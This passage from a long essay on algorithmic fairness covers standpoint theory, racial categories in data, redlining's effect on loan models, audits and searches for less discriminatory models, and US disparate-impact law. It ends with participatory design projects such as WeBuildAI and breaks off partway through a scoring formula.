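Standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, supports the first premise. A standpoint is an understanding of power that someone reaches by engaging with it from a disadvantaged position. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga stress that this differs from the perspective a person has simply by being a woman or being Black. Belonging to the group makes a person more likely to reach the standpoint, but she still has to engage actively with the issue. Standpoint theorists insist on this partly because treating the standpoint as automatic would imply that all members of a group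 think alike.

A woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage knows what the refusal did to her plans, but she cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the bank objected to her income, her neighbourhood or her race. She might work that out by comparing letters with her neighbours, reading about the bank's record or joining a campaign against it. A builder who had been through the same refusal and done none of these things would know that lending can go wrong, but not which part of a lending model to change.

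Standpoint theory claims that disadvantaged people can understand an institution better than those who benefit from it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga treat this claim as something to test case by case, and report that it has found support in parts of biomedical and social research. If the claim is right, it supports the view that diverse hiring is insufficient, but it does not support replacing diverse hiring with reading about discrimination. A white engineer who has only read about lending discrimination lacks the first-hand experience that the theory treats as a starting point.

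The career of the information scholar Safiya Noble shows how experience and study can combine. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Noble recalls searching Google in 2010 for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. She typed "black girls", and the first result was a pornographic site. She had worked in marketing for twelve years, much of it selling to Black and Latino customers, and the result shocked her. Her training in library and information science led her to connect it with how library databases had classified Black people long before search engines existed.

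Teachers at Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, also seem to think that identity and instruction contribute different things. The Mozilla Foundation describes two of them using education and the idea of intersectionality (how race, gender and other traits combine) to change how people learn and build technology.

### What builders of search and health software missed

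Noble argues that some automated decisions lack social and human context. She calls the result "technological redlining", after the practice of denying or overcharging for loans and insurance in Black neighbourhoods. By August 2012, Google had changed its algorithm, and pornography no longer led the results for "black girls". But searches about Latina and Asian girls still returned it. Someone who knew how often the media have sexualised women of colour would have had reason to check those searches too.

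However, Noble does not blame ignorance alone. She describes Google Search as an advertising business and suggests that its results reflect either wilful neglect or a wish to make money from racism and sexism. She wants governments to break up and regulate the largest technology companies. If profit is the main cause, educating engineers would not remove it. In an interview with Bulut (2018), Noble said that women and minority employees might spot racist output if companies hired and respected more of them, and that "those who know so little about society have no business designing" technology for it.

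Ruha Benjamin made a similar argument about the health-cost algorithm in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the audit in *Science*. She wrote that people who design and adopt such tools "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism". She uses the phrase "New Jim Code" for automated systems that hide, speed up and deepen racial discrimination while appearing neutral. The phrase refers to Jim Crow, the system of law and custom that enforced segregation in the United States.

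Benjamin explains the link by imagining a different history for Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what turned out to be cancer. The hospital admitted her to a segregated ward, and she died. In Benjamin's version, the hospital treats her and then runs a modern risk tool that predicts the cost of her care. Because hospitals have spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates the attention she needs, even if nobody sees her race. The staff send her home, the cancer advances and she dies.

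Benjamin objects to saying that Black patients "cost less" because the phrase describes a decision by institutions as if it were a feature of patients. She would also like tools that assess how institutions produce risk, whereas most current tools assess only individuals.

Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* adds that the developers could have learned about the problem with the label from historical and social research. That research would have helped more if they were unaware of the spending gap than if they knew about it and chose cost as the label because their customers wanted to save money.

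### What a race column records

Fairness metrics compare groups, so somebody has to decide who belongs to each group. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers give this decision too little thought. Hanna and colleagues treat race as socially constructed, meaning that people created its categories through law, politics and custom and could have created different ones. The categories still have real effects on people's lives.

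In the US census, for example, the same person could have changed category several times only because the rules changed. Interviewers used to decide a person's race, but in 1960 the census began to ask people to identify their own. A 1977 government directive set out five groups, one of them Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity, not a race, and allowed people to choose more than one race.

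Hanna and colleagues found that the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness relies on racial labels of unknown origin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, made different kinds of error for Black and white defendants. The company that made COMPAS reanalysed the data and disagreed. Both sides took each defendant's race from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the office had classified people, he did not know. Officers might have judged by appearance, copied another record or asked the defendant.

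"Race" can refer to several things, and each suits a different question. A loan application records the race that the applicant ticked. A loan officer who is rude to her because of her race is reacting to the race he thinks she is. If she decides not to apply elsewhere because she expects the same treatment, she is acting on the race she believes others see. An audit based only on the ticked box could therefore misjudge the effect of the officer's behaviour. Race can also be partly a result of inequality. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to report a lighter racial category after their social position improved, and a darker one after they lost jobs or went to prison.

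They therefore recommend studying racism instead of treating race as a cause. One of their examples is a review of predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast crime. Rashida Richardson and colleagues found that in nine of 13 places, the systems took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That history was enough to show that the data were a poor basis for forecasting crime, without comparing predictions by race.

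Hanna and colleagues want to keep racial categories, since abandoning them would hide inequality. They ask researchers to explain which categories they used and who assigned them, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible. But a single crude measure can still be useful. The audit of the health-cost algorithm used patients' self-reported race and found a large disparity.

### What housing history tells the builder of a loan model

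Suppose a US bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a personal loan. It has ten years of records on borrowers' incomes, debts, ZIP codes and loan terms, and on whether they repaid. It has removed race from these records. Someone who knows the history of housing segregation would ask about the ZIP codes, the record of defaults and the people missing from the data.

In the 1930s, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation mapped American cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red. Most Black neighbourhoods received that grade. The Federal Housing Administration largely declined to insure mortgages in such areas. Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but by then many Black families had missed decades of rising house prices, and many cities are still segregated. A postcode therefore carries information about race and past lending.

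Removing race from the data can leave information about race in other variables, such as postcode. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining. The builder could check how much the postcode improves predictions when the model already has income and debts, and drop it if it adds very little.

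Neighbourhood may also have affected the terms of the loans. Suppose two people each borrow $10,000 for three years, and each can spare $340 a month. The bank charges one of them 8% a year, so she owes about $313 a month, and she repays. It charges the other 20% because he lives in a formerly redlined area, so he owes about $372 a month, and he defaults. Their finances were identical, but the records show one reliable borrower and one unreliable one. A model trained on many such records will score people from that area as less reliable because of defaults that the higher interest rate caused, unless the builder includes the rate as an input and compares borrowers on the same terms.

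The bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it has no record of people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The history of lending gives reason to expect these gaps, but it does not show which way they distort the model. If loan officers approved only the strongest applicants from a redlined area, borrowers from that area will have repaid unusually well, and the model may rate the area too favourably. If officers approved ordinary applicants on bad terms, the model may rate the area too harshly. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, or by obtaining records of how they repaid other lenders.

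Knowing the history gives a builder reasons to run these checks, but it is harder to show that nobody would run them otherwise. Credit analysts already try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which they call "reject inference", because it affects profits. They have less commercial reason to ask whether the bank's own prices caused some of the defaults.

### Five abstraction traps

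Computer scientists learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit makes many attempts at fairness fail, because fairness is a property of a whole system, such as a court or a labour market. They describe five "traps", which the table applies to the bank.

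| Trap | What the builders fail to consider | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The whole system that is supposed to be fair | Staff override the model's refusals more often for applicants they find familiar |
| Portability | A tool made for one setting may do harm in another | The bank uses a model built for city workers to assess seasonal farm workers |
| Formalism | No formula captures the full meaning of fairness | Approval rates are equal, but one group gets more expensive loans |
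| Ripple effect | A new tool changes how people behave and what they value | Staff stop asking about an applicant's circumstances once they have a score |
| Solutionism | The best remedy may not be a technology | Applicants need lower fees more than they need a better score |

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its developers may guarantee that the racial disparity will stay below some limit if judges follow the recommended thresholds. But judges follow them only some of the time. If they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee fails, even though the software works as promised. The developers can avoid this mistake only by finding out how judges behave.

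A model's purpose also lies outside its inputs and outputs. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention two systems that both predict loan default. One is used to offer borrowers academic support to help them avoid default. The other helps a lender shame borrowers in public replies on their social networks. Both systems could get the same result on a test of their predictions alone.

Selbst and colleagues describe the traps through arguments and illustrative cases. They did not measure how often builders fall into them, or whether builders who know about them do better. They show that a builder needs information from outside the code. Some of it is specific to a courthouse or a bank branch and will not be in any textbook on discrimination.

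### Does every builder need the training?

The three-step argument shows at most that someone who influences a design choice must know how discrimination works when the team makes that choice. Daniels and colleagues want everyone involved to know this. Companies do not usually require everyone on a project to have other kinds of expertise. A hospital software firm, for example, employs doctors but does not require all of its programmers to have medical training.

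In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) favour collaboration and criticise the hope of producing "ethical unicorns", programmers who add a little ethics to their technical training and then expect to solve social problems themselves. They point out that engineers are often absent when executives, sales staff and others make the decisions that lead to harm. Training only the engineers would leave these other decision-makers without the knowledge they need.

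Raji and colleagues looked at 254 university courses on AI ethics to see which disciplines they drew on, though full syllabuses were available for only 84. Computer science departments ran 83 of the 254 courses, more than any other kind of department, and explicitly interdisciplinary departments ran four. Computing courses mostly approached ethics with computational and engineering methods, and their reading lists favoured computer scientists. Courses in the humanities and social sciences rarely assigned work by computer scientists, and some taught that quantitative remedies cannot deal with certain harms. Only one course taught methods from the humanities and social sciences to supplement computational thinking, and none listed the limits of its own discipline as a topic. Syllabuses don't fully record what teachers say in class, but they do show which authors teachers expect students to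 read.

They recommend joint courses and projects, with contributions from people who have experienced unjust algorithms first-hand. For *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*, Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 instructors about a related approach. In this approach, students examine how a system affects different groups and design with those groups' needs in mind.

A specialist can help only if someone consults her. At CarCorp, the car-loan company whose analysts suggested a credit-score threshold of 500, a sociologist down the corridor could have helped only if somebody had realised that the threshold raised a question for her. This is the best reason to teach every builder something about discrimination, but it supports much less teaching than the full programme of racial literacy. Raji and colleagues want students to learn to judge when a problem needs methods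 other than their own, which may be enough to prompt a programmer to ask for help.

Developers can also gain some of this knowledge from written questions. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions for developers, such as whether the software will raise the importance of measurable values and lower that of unmeasurable ones. Developers may still need a specialist to answer them.

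### How different fields would change the same model

"Expertise in discrimination" covers fields that disagree about what discrimination is. Suppose a bank's new model rejects 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants.

Economists commonly distinguish two explanations for discrimination. The first, developed by Gary Becker in the 1950s, is that some lenders dislike dealing with a group and will give up profit to avoid it. They hold the group to a higher standard, so among borrowers who were only just approved, members of that group should repay better than others. An economist would look for that pattern in the old loans. The second is statistical discrimination, in which a lender with little information about an individual judges her by the average for her group. The remedy would be better information about individuals, such as a record of rent payments, so that the model relies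 less on postcode.

A lawyer would ask whether the bank treated people differently because of race or applied a neutral rule that had unequal effects. Selbst and colleagues describe how US employment law has handled unequal effects. Regulators compare selection rates. The employer must then show that its test relates to the job and meets a business need, but the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Where a similar rule applies to lending, a lawyer would have the bank compare several equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The lawyer might also reject a simple technical fix, such as setting a lower threshold for Black applicants, because it could itself count as unequal treatment.

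Psychologists study how people form judgements, including biased ones they are unaware of. A psychologist would examine cases where staff overrode the model or decided which documents to request. If the model had learned to copy loan officers' decisions, a psychologist would want it to predict repayment instead.

A sociologist would ask why the two groups arrive at the bank with different savings and credit histories. The answer might lead the bank to change the product rather than the model, for example by accepting smaller deposits. Scholars in sociology and related fields also disagree with each other. Schelenz (2025) contrasts Black feminism with Marxist, decolonial and queer theory, which also examine power, and values Black feminism for its attention to people at the intersection of race, gender and class. A team that followed this approach would check refusals for Black women separately,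 because an average for all Black applicants could hide a higher refusal rate among the women.

These accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same numbers. Suppose adjusting for income reduces the 15-point gap to 10, and adjusting for savings as well reduces it to 2. Ferrara proposes a statistical test for whether applicants with the same relevant features receive different rankings because of their group, but someone first has to decide which features are relevant. An economist who thinks savings are a legitimate sign of ability to repay might say 2 points need explaining. A sociologist might say 15, because exclusion from housing and jobs helped cause the differences in savings and income. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann goes further and rejects the comparison. As Hanna and colleagues report, scholars who share this view think it makes no sense to imagine two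 people identical except for race, because race has shaped so much of their lives.

Hiring an expert will therefore help the bank understand what each answer assumes, but someone will still have to choose between the answers.

### The objection that the expertise is political

Critics say much of this expertise is a political programme presented as knowledge. They believe fairness means treating each applicant as an individual, without regard to race, and that training builders to think about race at every step abandons this principle. They also deny that unequal outcomes show discrimination. The economist Thomas Sowell has long argued that groups differ in age, location, skills and much else, so unequal outcomes are normal even where nobody discriminates. On this view, a builder who learns to see every gap as structural racism will alter accurate predictions and make loans that people cannot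 repay, which hurts the borrowers. A 2025 US order against "woke AI" also lists systemic racism and intersectionality among the ideas it objects to.

Critics also worry about dissent. In 2017 James Damore, an engineer at Google, circulated a memo in which he called the company an "ideological echo chamber" and argued that average differences between men and women partly explain why fewer women work in technology. Google fired him. Noble, who says he called women psychologically inferior in the memo, cites it as evidence of sexism among the people who build search engines. Damore's supporters say his dismissal shows that technology companies punish one side of the argument.

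Critics can point to some of the works in this field. Daniels and colleagues describe five stages of emotional development, from "denial" ("I don't see a problem here") to a commitment to stopping the harm of racism. An engineer who carefully examined a system and found no racial problem could be classed as in denial for reporting that. Hanna and colleagues criticise "liberal" approaches to equality and quote activists who want to abolish prisons. Raji and colleagues value the humanities partly for their "emancipatory" goals. A company that made all of this compulsory would be asking employees to accept contested political views.

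The main reply is that disputed fields still contain knowledge. Economists disagree about taxes, often along political lines, but a government that ignored economics when setting them would make avoidable mistakes. People of any political view can check that federal agencies marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, that a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and that hospitals spent less on equally sick Black patients. Builders can use these facts without supporting proposals such as breaking up Google. The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm, for example, confirmed the audit's main finding on its own data and did not need to adopt Benjamin's account of racism to do so.

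This reply works best for facts about what happened. It is weaker for explanations, because the evidence often fits more than one. It also does not cover the commitment to action, which is one of the three foundations of racial literacy but not a kind of knowledge. An employer could teach the history of redlining, present Becker and Sowell alongside Benjamin, and leave employees to form their own political views.

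It is hard for builders to leave politics out, as some critics want, because the bank has to decide whether savings are a legitimate reason for refusal, and leaving the model as it is also decides the matter. Selbst and colleagues accept that fairness is politically contested and conclude that communities should be able to define and revise it together. They warn that fixing one definition in code means taking sides without an open process. This applies to experts in discrimination as much as to programmers, because knowing how a gap arose does not give them the authority to decide what the bank owes the people it refuses.

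## The case that data, measurement and incentives matter more than who builds

Some economists and computer scientists think that who builds an algorithm matters less than whether anyone checks it. They attribute most unfairness to faults in the label, the data or the training, which people can find by measuring. Engineers of any background can then correct these faults, and the law can give their employers a reason to do so.

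*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a full version of this argument. It begins with the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. A manager who turns down a woman for a job may lie about the reason or not know it, and an investigator cannot rerun the decision with a man's name on the application. If an algorithm made the decision, she can run that test and repeat it for thousands of applicants. She doesn't need to understand the code, because she can learn most of what she needs from the training data and the outputs.

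### Why algorithms may be easier to correct than people

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote that article, compares two of his own studies in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers had to write a bank of résumés, fax them to employers, set up phone numbers with voicemail and wait for months. He describes the second study, the audit of the health-cost algorithm, as a routine statistical exercise.

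The remedies differed too. The résumé study found bias on average but did not show which employers were at fault, and Mullainathan thinks training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. After the health audit, many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help with a better label. Mullainathan compares the algorithm to a camera calibrated for white skin, which is easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

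This comparison depends on access, which the health auditors had. Latanya Sweeney had to study search advertising from outside, a method closer to that of the résumé study. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want companies to store their training data and the other components of an algorithm for inspection. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such safeguards. They point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Mullainathan also wants a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors.

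### What people choose and what the data determine

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", a program that learns from past records, from the "screener" it produces, which scores each new applicant. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs the trainer may use, and the training procedure, including which records to train on. Kleinberg and colleagues show mathematically that any discrimination in the screener comes from these three choices. Groups may still receive different scores because their circumstances differ, for example if one group attended worse schools.

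Kleinberg and colleagues argue that once someone has fixed the outcome to predict, the available inputs and the records, the data largely determine how much each input counts. This is their reply to the common question of who will write the software that ranks applicants to a police force, and whether that person has ever lived in a distressed neighbourhood. If left-handed officers have done as well as right-handed ones, the training algorithm will give handedness no weight, whoever runs it. An outsider with the same materials can repeat the training, and a much more accurate result would suggest that the company had been careless or had tampered with its model.

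The builders' background could still affect the earlier choices. A police hiring model trained to predict arrests will favour different recruits from one trained to predict good relations with residents. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this and call the people who build algorithms the algorithms' "Achilles' heel". But an investigator can examine each choice. She can ask whether predicting another outcome in the company's own data would have produced a smaller gap, whether similar companies collect other inputs, and whether the training records resemble the people who apply. If the company says it predicts attendance because it values attendance most, she can check that claim against years of its performance reviews.

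Measurement sometimes supports remedies that many people would reject at first, such as giving a model data on gender or race. Suppose managers rate men accurately but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without data on gender has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women. If it is given gender, it can learn to ignore the ratings for women. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated college admissions with data on a national sample of teenagers. A model that used race could admit substantially more Black students than one that ignored it, with the same average grades. Discrimination law often forbids using gender or race as inputs.

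### Reweighting an unrepresentative sample

When a dataset contains too few members of a group, builders can give each of that group's records more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If a group makes up 50% of the population but only 10% of the data, each of its records gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Everyone else's records get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the 100 from the underrepresented group then have a total weight of 500, the same as the other 900.

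Suppose a test result is equally common in both groups, but 60% of people with that result are ill in the underrepresented group, compared with 20% in the other. A model without group membership as an input would estimate their risk from the raw data as 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. With the weights, it would estimate 40%, which is correct for the population as a whole. If a hospital refers everyone with an estimated risk of at least 30%, it would refer these patients only with reweighting. The estimate is still too low for the underrepresented group and too high for the other, and correcting this requires another input that distinguishes the groups.

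Reweighting adds no new information about the smaller group. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 1,000² ÷ 2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 records are about as informative as 360 drawn evenly from the population. An error in one of the smaller group's records also counts nine times as much as an error in any other record.

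Reweighting cannot correct a wrong label. In the earlier example of two groups with unequal access to care, a patient with 10 units of illness cost only $7,000, and a weight of 5 counts that same record five times. The model gets better at predicting this group's spending, but the spending still understates the group's illness.

The effect of changing the data is also hard to predict. In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe reweighting and similar methods as trial and error, because nobody can reliably calculate which changes to the data will produce a chosen result. Their example is an image generator meant to match US labour statistics on the share of women in each profession. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and they know of no training method that achieves the target.

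This is a serious problem for developers of large generative models, who would find it expensive to retrain after each failed attempt. It matters less for a bank with a small credit model, because the bank can reweight the data, measure the result and try again. The argument for measurement depends on builders being able to check a result, even if they could not have predicted it.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

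Training a model usually involves some chance, for example in which records the builders set aside for testing. If they train the same kind of model several times, the models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call this "model multiplicity". It allows a company to set a minimum accuracy and then choose the model with the smallest gap between groups.

Suppose a bank's model rejects 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. The bank then trains three more models and requires an accuracy of at least 84%.

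| Model | Accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Second | 84.0% | 83% | 74% | 9 points |
| Third | 84.2% | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Fourth | 79.5% | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The bank would choose the second model. The fourth has a smaller gap but is not accurate enough. The method doesn't require anyone to know why the original model had a larger gap, so it appeals to people who doubt that builders need special expertise.

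*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company stop searching when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. This answers sceptics who object that a company could never prove it had searched enough, because the next model might always be better. The expected benefit depends on the chance of beating the best model so far and on the likely size of the improvement. After 60 random attempts, for example, the next has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. If it would then reduce the gap by 2 points, the expected gain is about 0.033 points. A company that values each point at $1,000 would gain about $33 on average, so it should not spend $50 on that attempt. A real company does not know these quantities in advance, so Hays and colleagues give a method for calculating an upper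 limit on the expected gain, which the company could show to a court.

They tested it by training about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Their cautious method usually trained tens of models more than necessary.

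Hays and colleagues trained each model on samples drawn from only 3,000 records, whereas lenders may have millions. Models trained on more data tend to be more alike, so a bank would probably gain less from retraining, and each attempt would cost more. The researchers present their figures to illustrate the method and do not expect them to hold across the industry.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes a different difficulty. A lending rule could approve everyone in the bank's old records who repaid, and every new applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no gap between groups among the new applicants, but it would ruin the bank. Developers normally catch such rules by testing them on records they have kept aside, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude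 that courts cannot rely on numbers alone and must also judge whether an alternative is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complicated than the original.

They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so nobody has a fast method that works in every case. They don't expect this to stop companies from finding such models in practice. In some of their tests, random retraining reduced the gap on new data without lowering performance.

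### Who has to search under US law

Disparate-impact law, which covers unintended unequal effects, provides the legal reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative. If the company shows a business need, the claimant usually has to identify one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studies how claimants could do this with little money and little information about the model.

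Since December 2025, New Jersey has placed this burden on the company in cases about housing and home loans. Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the company must show that no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. It can meet the burden by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice, which gives it a reason to look for alternatives and keep a record. Claimants cannot challenge a policy that the company is still debating internally, so it can test models freely before choosing one.

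The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit rules. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Civil rights and community groups are suing to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*).

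New Jersey's rule also faces a lawsuit, which Romero (2026) describes in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The objection could extend to the search for a less discriminatory model, because a bank that chooses between equally accurate models by their racial gap takes race into account, even if the model never uses an applicant's race. No judge had ruled by early September 2026.

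### Who decides what to measure

Those who want diverse or expert builders reply that each of these techniques begins after someone has made the important decisions. Builders need a list of groups and the right population to compare them with before they can reweight data, and they need a label and a measure of disparity before they can search for a better model. Laufer and colleagues take the label and the dataset as given. A search among models that predict medical costs might find one that selects more Black patients, but that model would still rank patients by cost, which is a poor measure of illness. The bank would also still have to decide whether differences in savings justify part of the gap in its approvals.

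Supporters of audits and liability answer that outsiders can force a company to face these decisions, whoever its builders are. Laufer and colleagues note that claimants can challenge the label and the dataset in court. A claimant who lost out because of a label has a reason to question it that the developers may have lacked. Employers also have a reason to question their suppliers, because New Jersey holds them responsible for tools they buy from others, as Boudjalis (2026) explains in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*. Regulators can also spread knowledge by publishing examples, which employers can act on without hiring a sociologist. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025) describes one about a hiring tool that learns from a mostly white and male workforce and then favours similar applicants.

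This answer weakens the claim that builders must have the expertise. Somebody still needs it, because an auditor who compared patients only by cost would have approved the health algorithm. Audits and lawsuits also tend to come after people have been harmed, while a knowledgeable builder might prevent the harm. Mullainathan's father compared the algorithm's builders to those who had calibrated photographic equipment for white skin, and Mullainathan agrees that both groups failed to appreciate the diversity of the people their tools might be used on. Advocates of diverse teams would say such a team is more likely to notice this oversight before release.

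The case for measurement also depends on governments being willing to collect the data. In May 2026 the CFPB cut the data it collects on small-business lending. Lenders no longer have to report their prices or their reasons for refusing a loan, and the CFPB dropped detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. An outside auditor who relies on those records will find it harder to see which groups pay more or why lenders refuse them loans.

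## The case that affected people should share in the decisions

Auditors, regulators and courts usually examine an algorithm after a company or government has decided to build it. Some designers and activists want the people it will affect to share in that decision. They think neither a diverse staff nor trained experts can stand in for those people, because a bank's employees do not speak for its loan applicants and a sociologist does not have to live with being refused a loan.

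Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish two reasons for participation. One is that it gives better results, since people know things about their own needs that builders do not. The other is that people ought to have a say in decisions that affect them. Evidence about how fair the resulting algorithms are is relevant only to the first reason.

The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers and unions wanted a say over new technology in their workplaces. Large US companies then adopted it to improve office products and cut costs. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Power to the People?* that the American version did not have to benefit the people who took part.

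### Why diverse employees may not be enough

In *Design Practices* (2020), a chapter of *Design Justice*, the scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock calls diverse hiring "a necessary first move" but argues that most managers think of diversity in terms of the business case. McKinsey supported that case by linking more diverse executive teams to higher earnings. A diverse team at such a company still builds what the company expects to sell. For example, a Black engineer at a firm that sells fraud-detection software might make it more accurate for Black claimants, but she probably can't decide that the customer needs something else.

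Costanza-Chock also cites research in which even diverse teams tended to imagine a user from the dominant group, unless someone had specified traits such as the user's race, age or language. Studying real users does not always correct this. People who find a product useless stop using it, so a company that studies its current users learns little about those who left, and the next version suits them no better.

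Designers also cannot learn enough by simulating the experiences of affected people. In "disability simulation", a non-disabled person uses a wheelchair to find out what being disabled is like. She lacks the skills that wheelchair users have developed, so she underestimates what they can do. She may then want to design a device that helps people walk, when many wheelchair users would prefer more accessible buildings.

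The Design Justice Network observes that the people most harmed by design tend to have the least influence over it, and asks designers to put those people's voices at the centre. Its *Design Justice Principles*, last updated in 2018, also put a design's effect on the community ahead of the designer's intentions and describe the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert. Costanza-Chock wants affected communities to lead the work and own what it produces.

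These are good reasons to think that participation helps, but they do not show that it is always necessary. Outside researchers and the manufacturer, not patients, found a better label for the health-cost algorithm.

### From being consulted to owning the system

"Participation" can give people very different amounts of power. When builders consult people, they ask for opinions but still make the decisions themselves. For example, Amsterdam's city government consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates about a fraud-detection model. The council told the city to abandon the model, but the city continued with it.

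In co-design, affected people do part of the design themselves. At a food charity in Pittsburgh, donors, volunteer drivers and food pantries built the rule for distributing donations, but the charity's staff kept the final say over each delivery.

People with a veto can stop a system, or a particular use of it. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Companies wanted the recordings, but the speakers refused because they did not want firms with no connection to the language to shape its future. Birhane and colleagues treat this refusal as a form of participation. It works as a veto because the speakers control recordings the companies need, not through any legal or contractual right to vote on the companies' products.

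Owners decide what to build as well as how to build it. Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people who work on machine translation for African languages. Its members own the process. They define the research together, vote on agendas, collect the data, and build and check the models. They have less control over what others do with the results, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use the community's shared data and tools in their own products and keep the profits.

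People can have a veto over a system without a role in designing it, or the reverse. Welfare recipients who could block a fraud model might still have no say over what the city did instead. The Pittsburgh food pantries helped to write a rule that they could not have cancelled.

### Building a rule by vote

The Pittsburgh project is the most fully developed example of co-design. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation, sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day, and often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

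The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but it was unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives favour recipients in those areas, while sending food to poorer areas can mean longer drives. The method has six steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors, drawing on earlier interviews about fair allocation. They included travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food.
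2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the donation. A program learned a model of that person's preferences from the answers.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule, which gave points for each factor.
4. These participants compared their two models on 50 new pairs and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule.
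5. Participants suggested how much voting power each group should have, and the researchers averaged their answers.
6. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The program combines the rankings and shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the decision.

The learned model gives each possible recipient a score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

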